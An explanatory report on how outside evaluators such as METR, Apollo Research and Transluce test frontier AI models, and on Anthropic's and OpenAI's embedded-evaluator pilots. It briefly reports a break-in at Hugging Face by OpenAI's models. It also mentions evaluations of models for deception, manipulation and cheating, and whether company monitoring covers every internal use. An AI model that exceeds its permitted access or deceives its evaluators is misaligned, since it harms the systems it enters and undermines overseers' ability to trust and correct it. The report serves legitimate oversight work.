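Outside evaluators have often had to work at the companies' pace. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It ran only a few tests of its own. Evaluators working this way can find gaps in a company's argument, but they are unlikely to discover that the company's own tests were too easy on the model.

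Finding gaps is still useful. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, and concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support this claim. But the terms of such reviews have sometimes been weak. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the reviewers worked only from the company's internal report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

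Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is too late, because some of the most serious risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. A short, nonprofit-style outside test also misses the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behavior and would benefit from contracts for embedded work, but the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models supports its argument, since the problem arose much earlier in development than a final test would take place.

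In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to its own employees' access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Sizov (2026) describes the terms in a report for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. The six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't block their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and the design of its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

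Such access could make low scores much more trustworthy, because the assessors can see how hard the company tried. Readers benefit less if the evidence stays secret, as most of the best evidence did in METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic. Lorica also notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

OpenAI announced its own program on November 16. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the program appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with limits on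 what it can see. Apollo has the right to explain those limits publicly, so readers should at least be able to tell what the team could not check.

Both pilots that the assessors have described so far concern how models behave more than what dangerous things they can do. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce will examine how well those tests measure the behavior they are meant to, a question researchers began asking about reading tests when they removed the passages.
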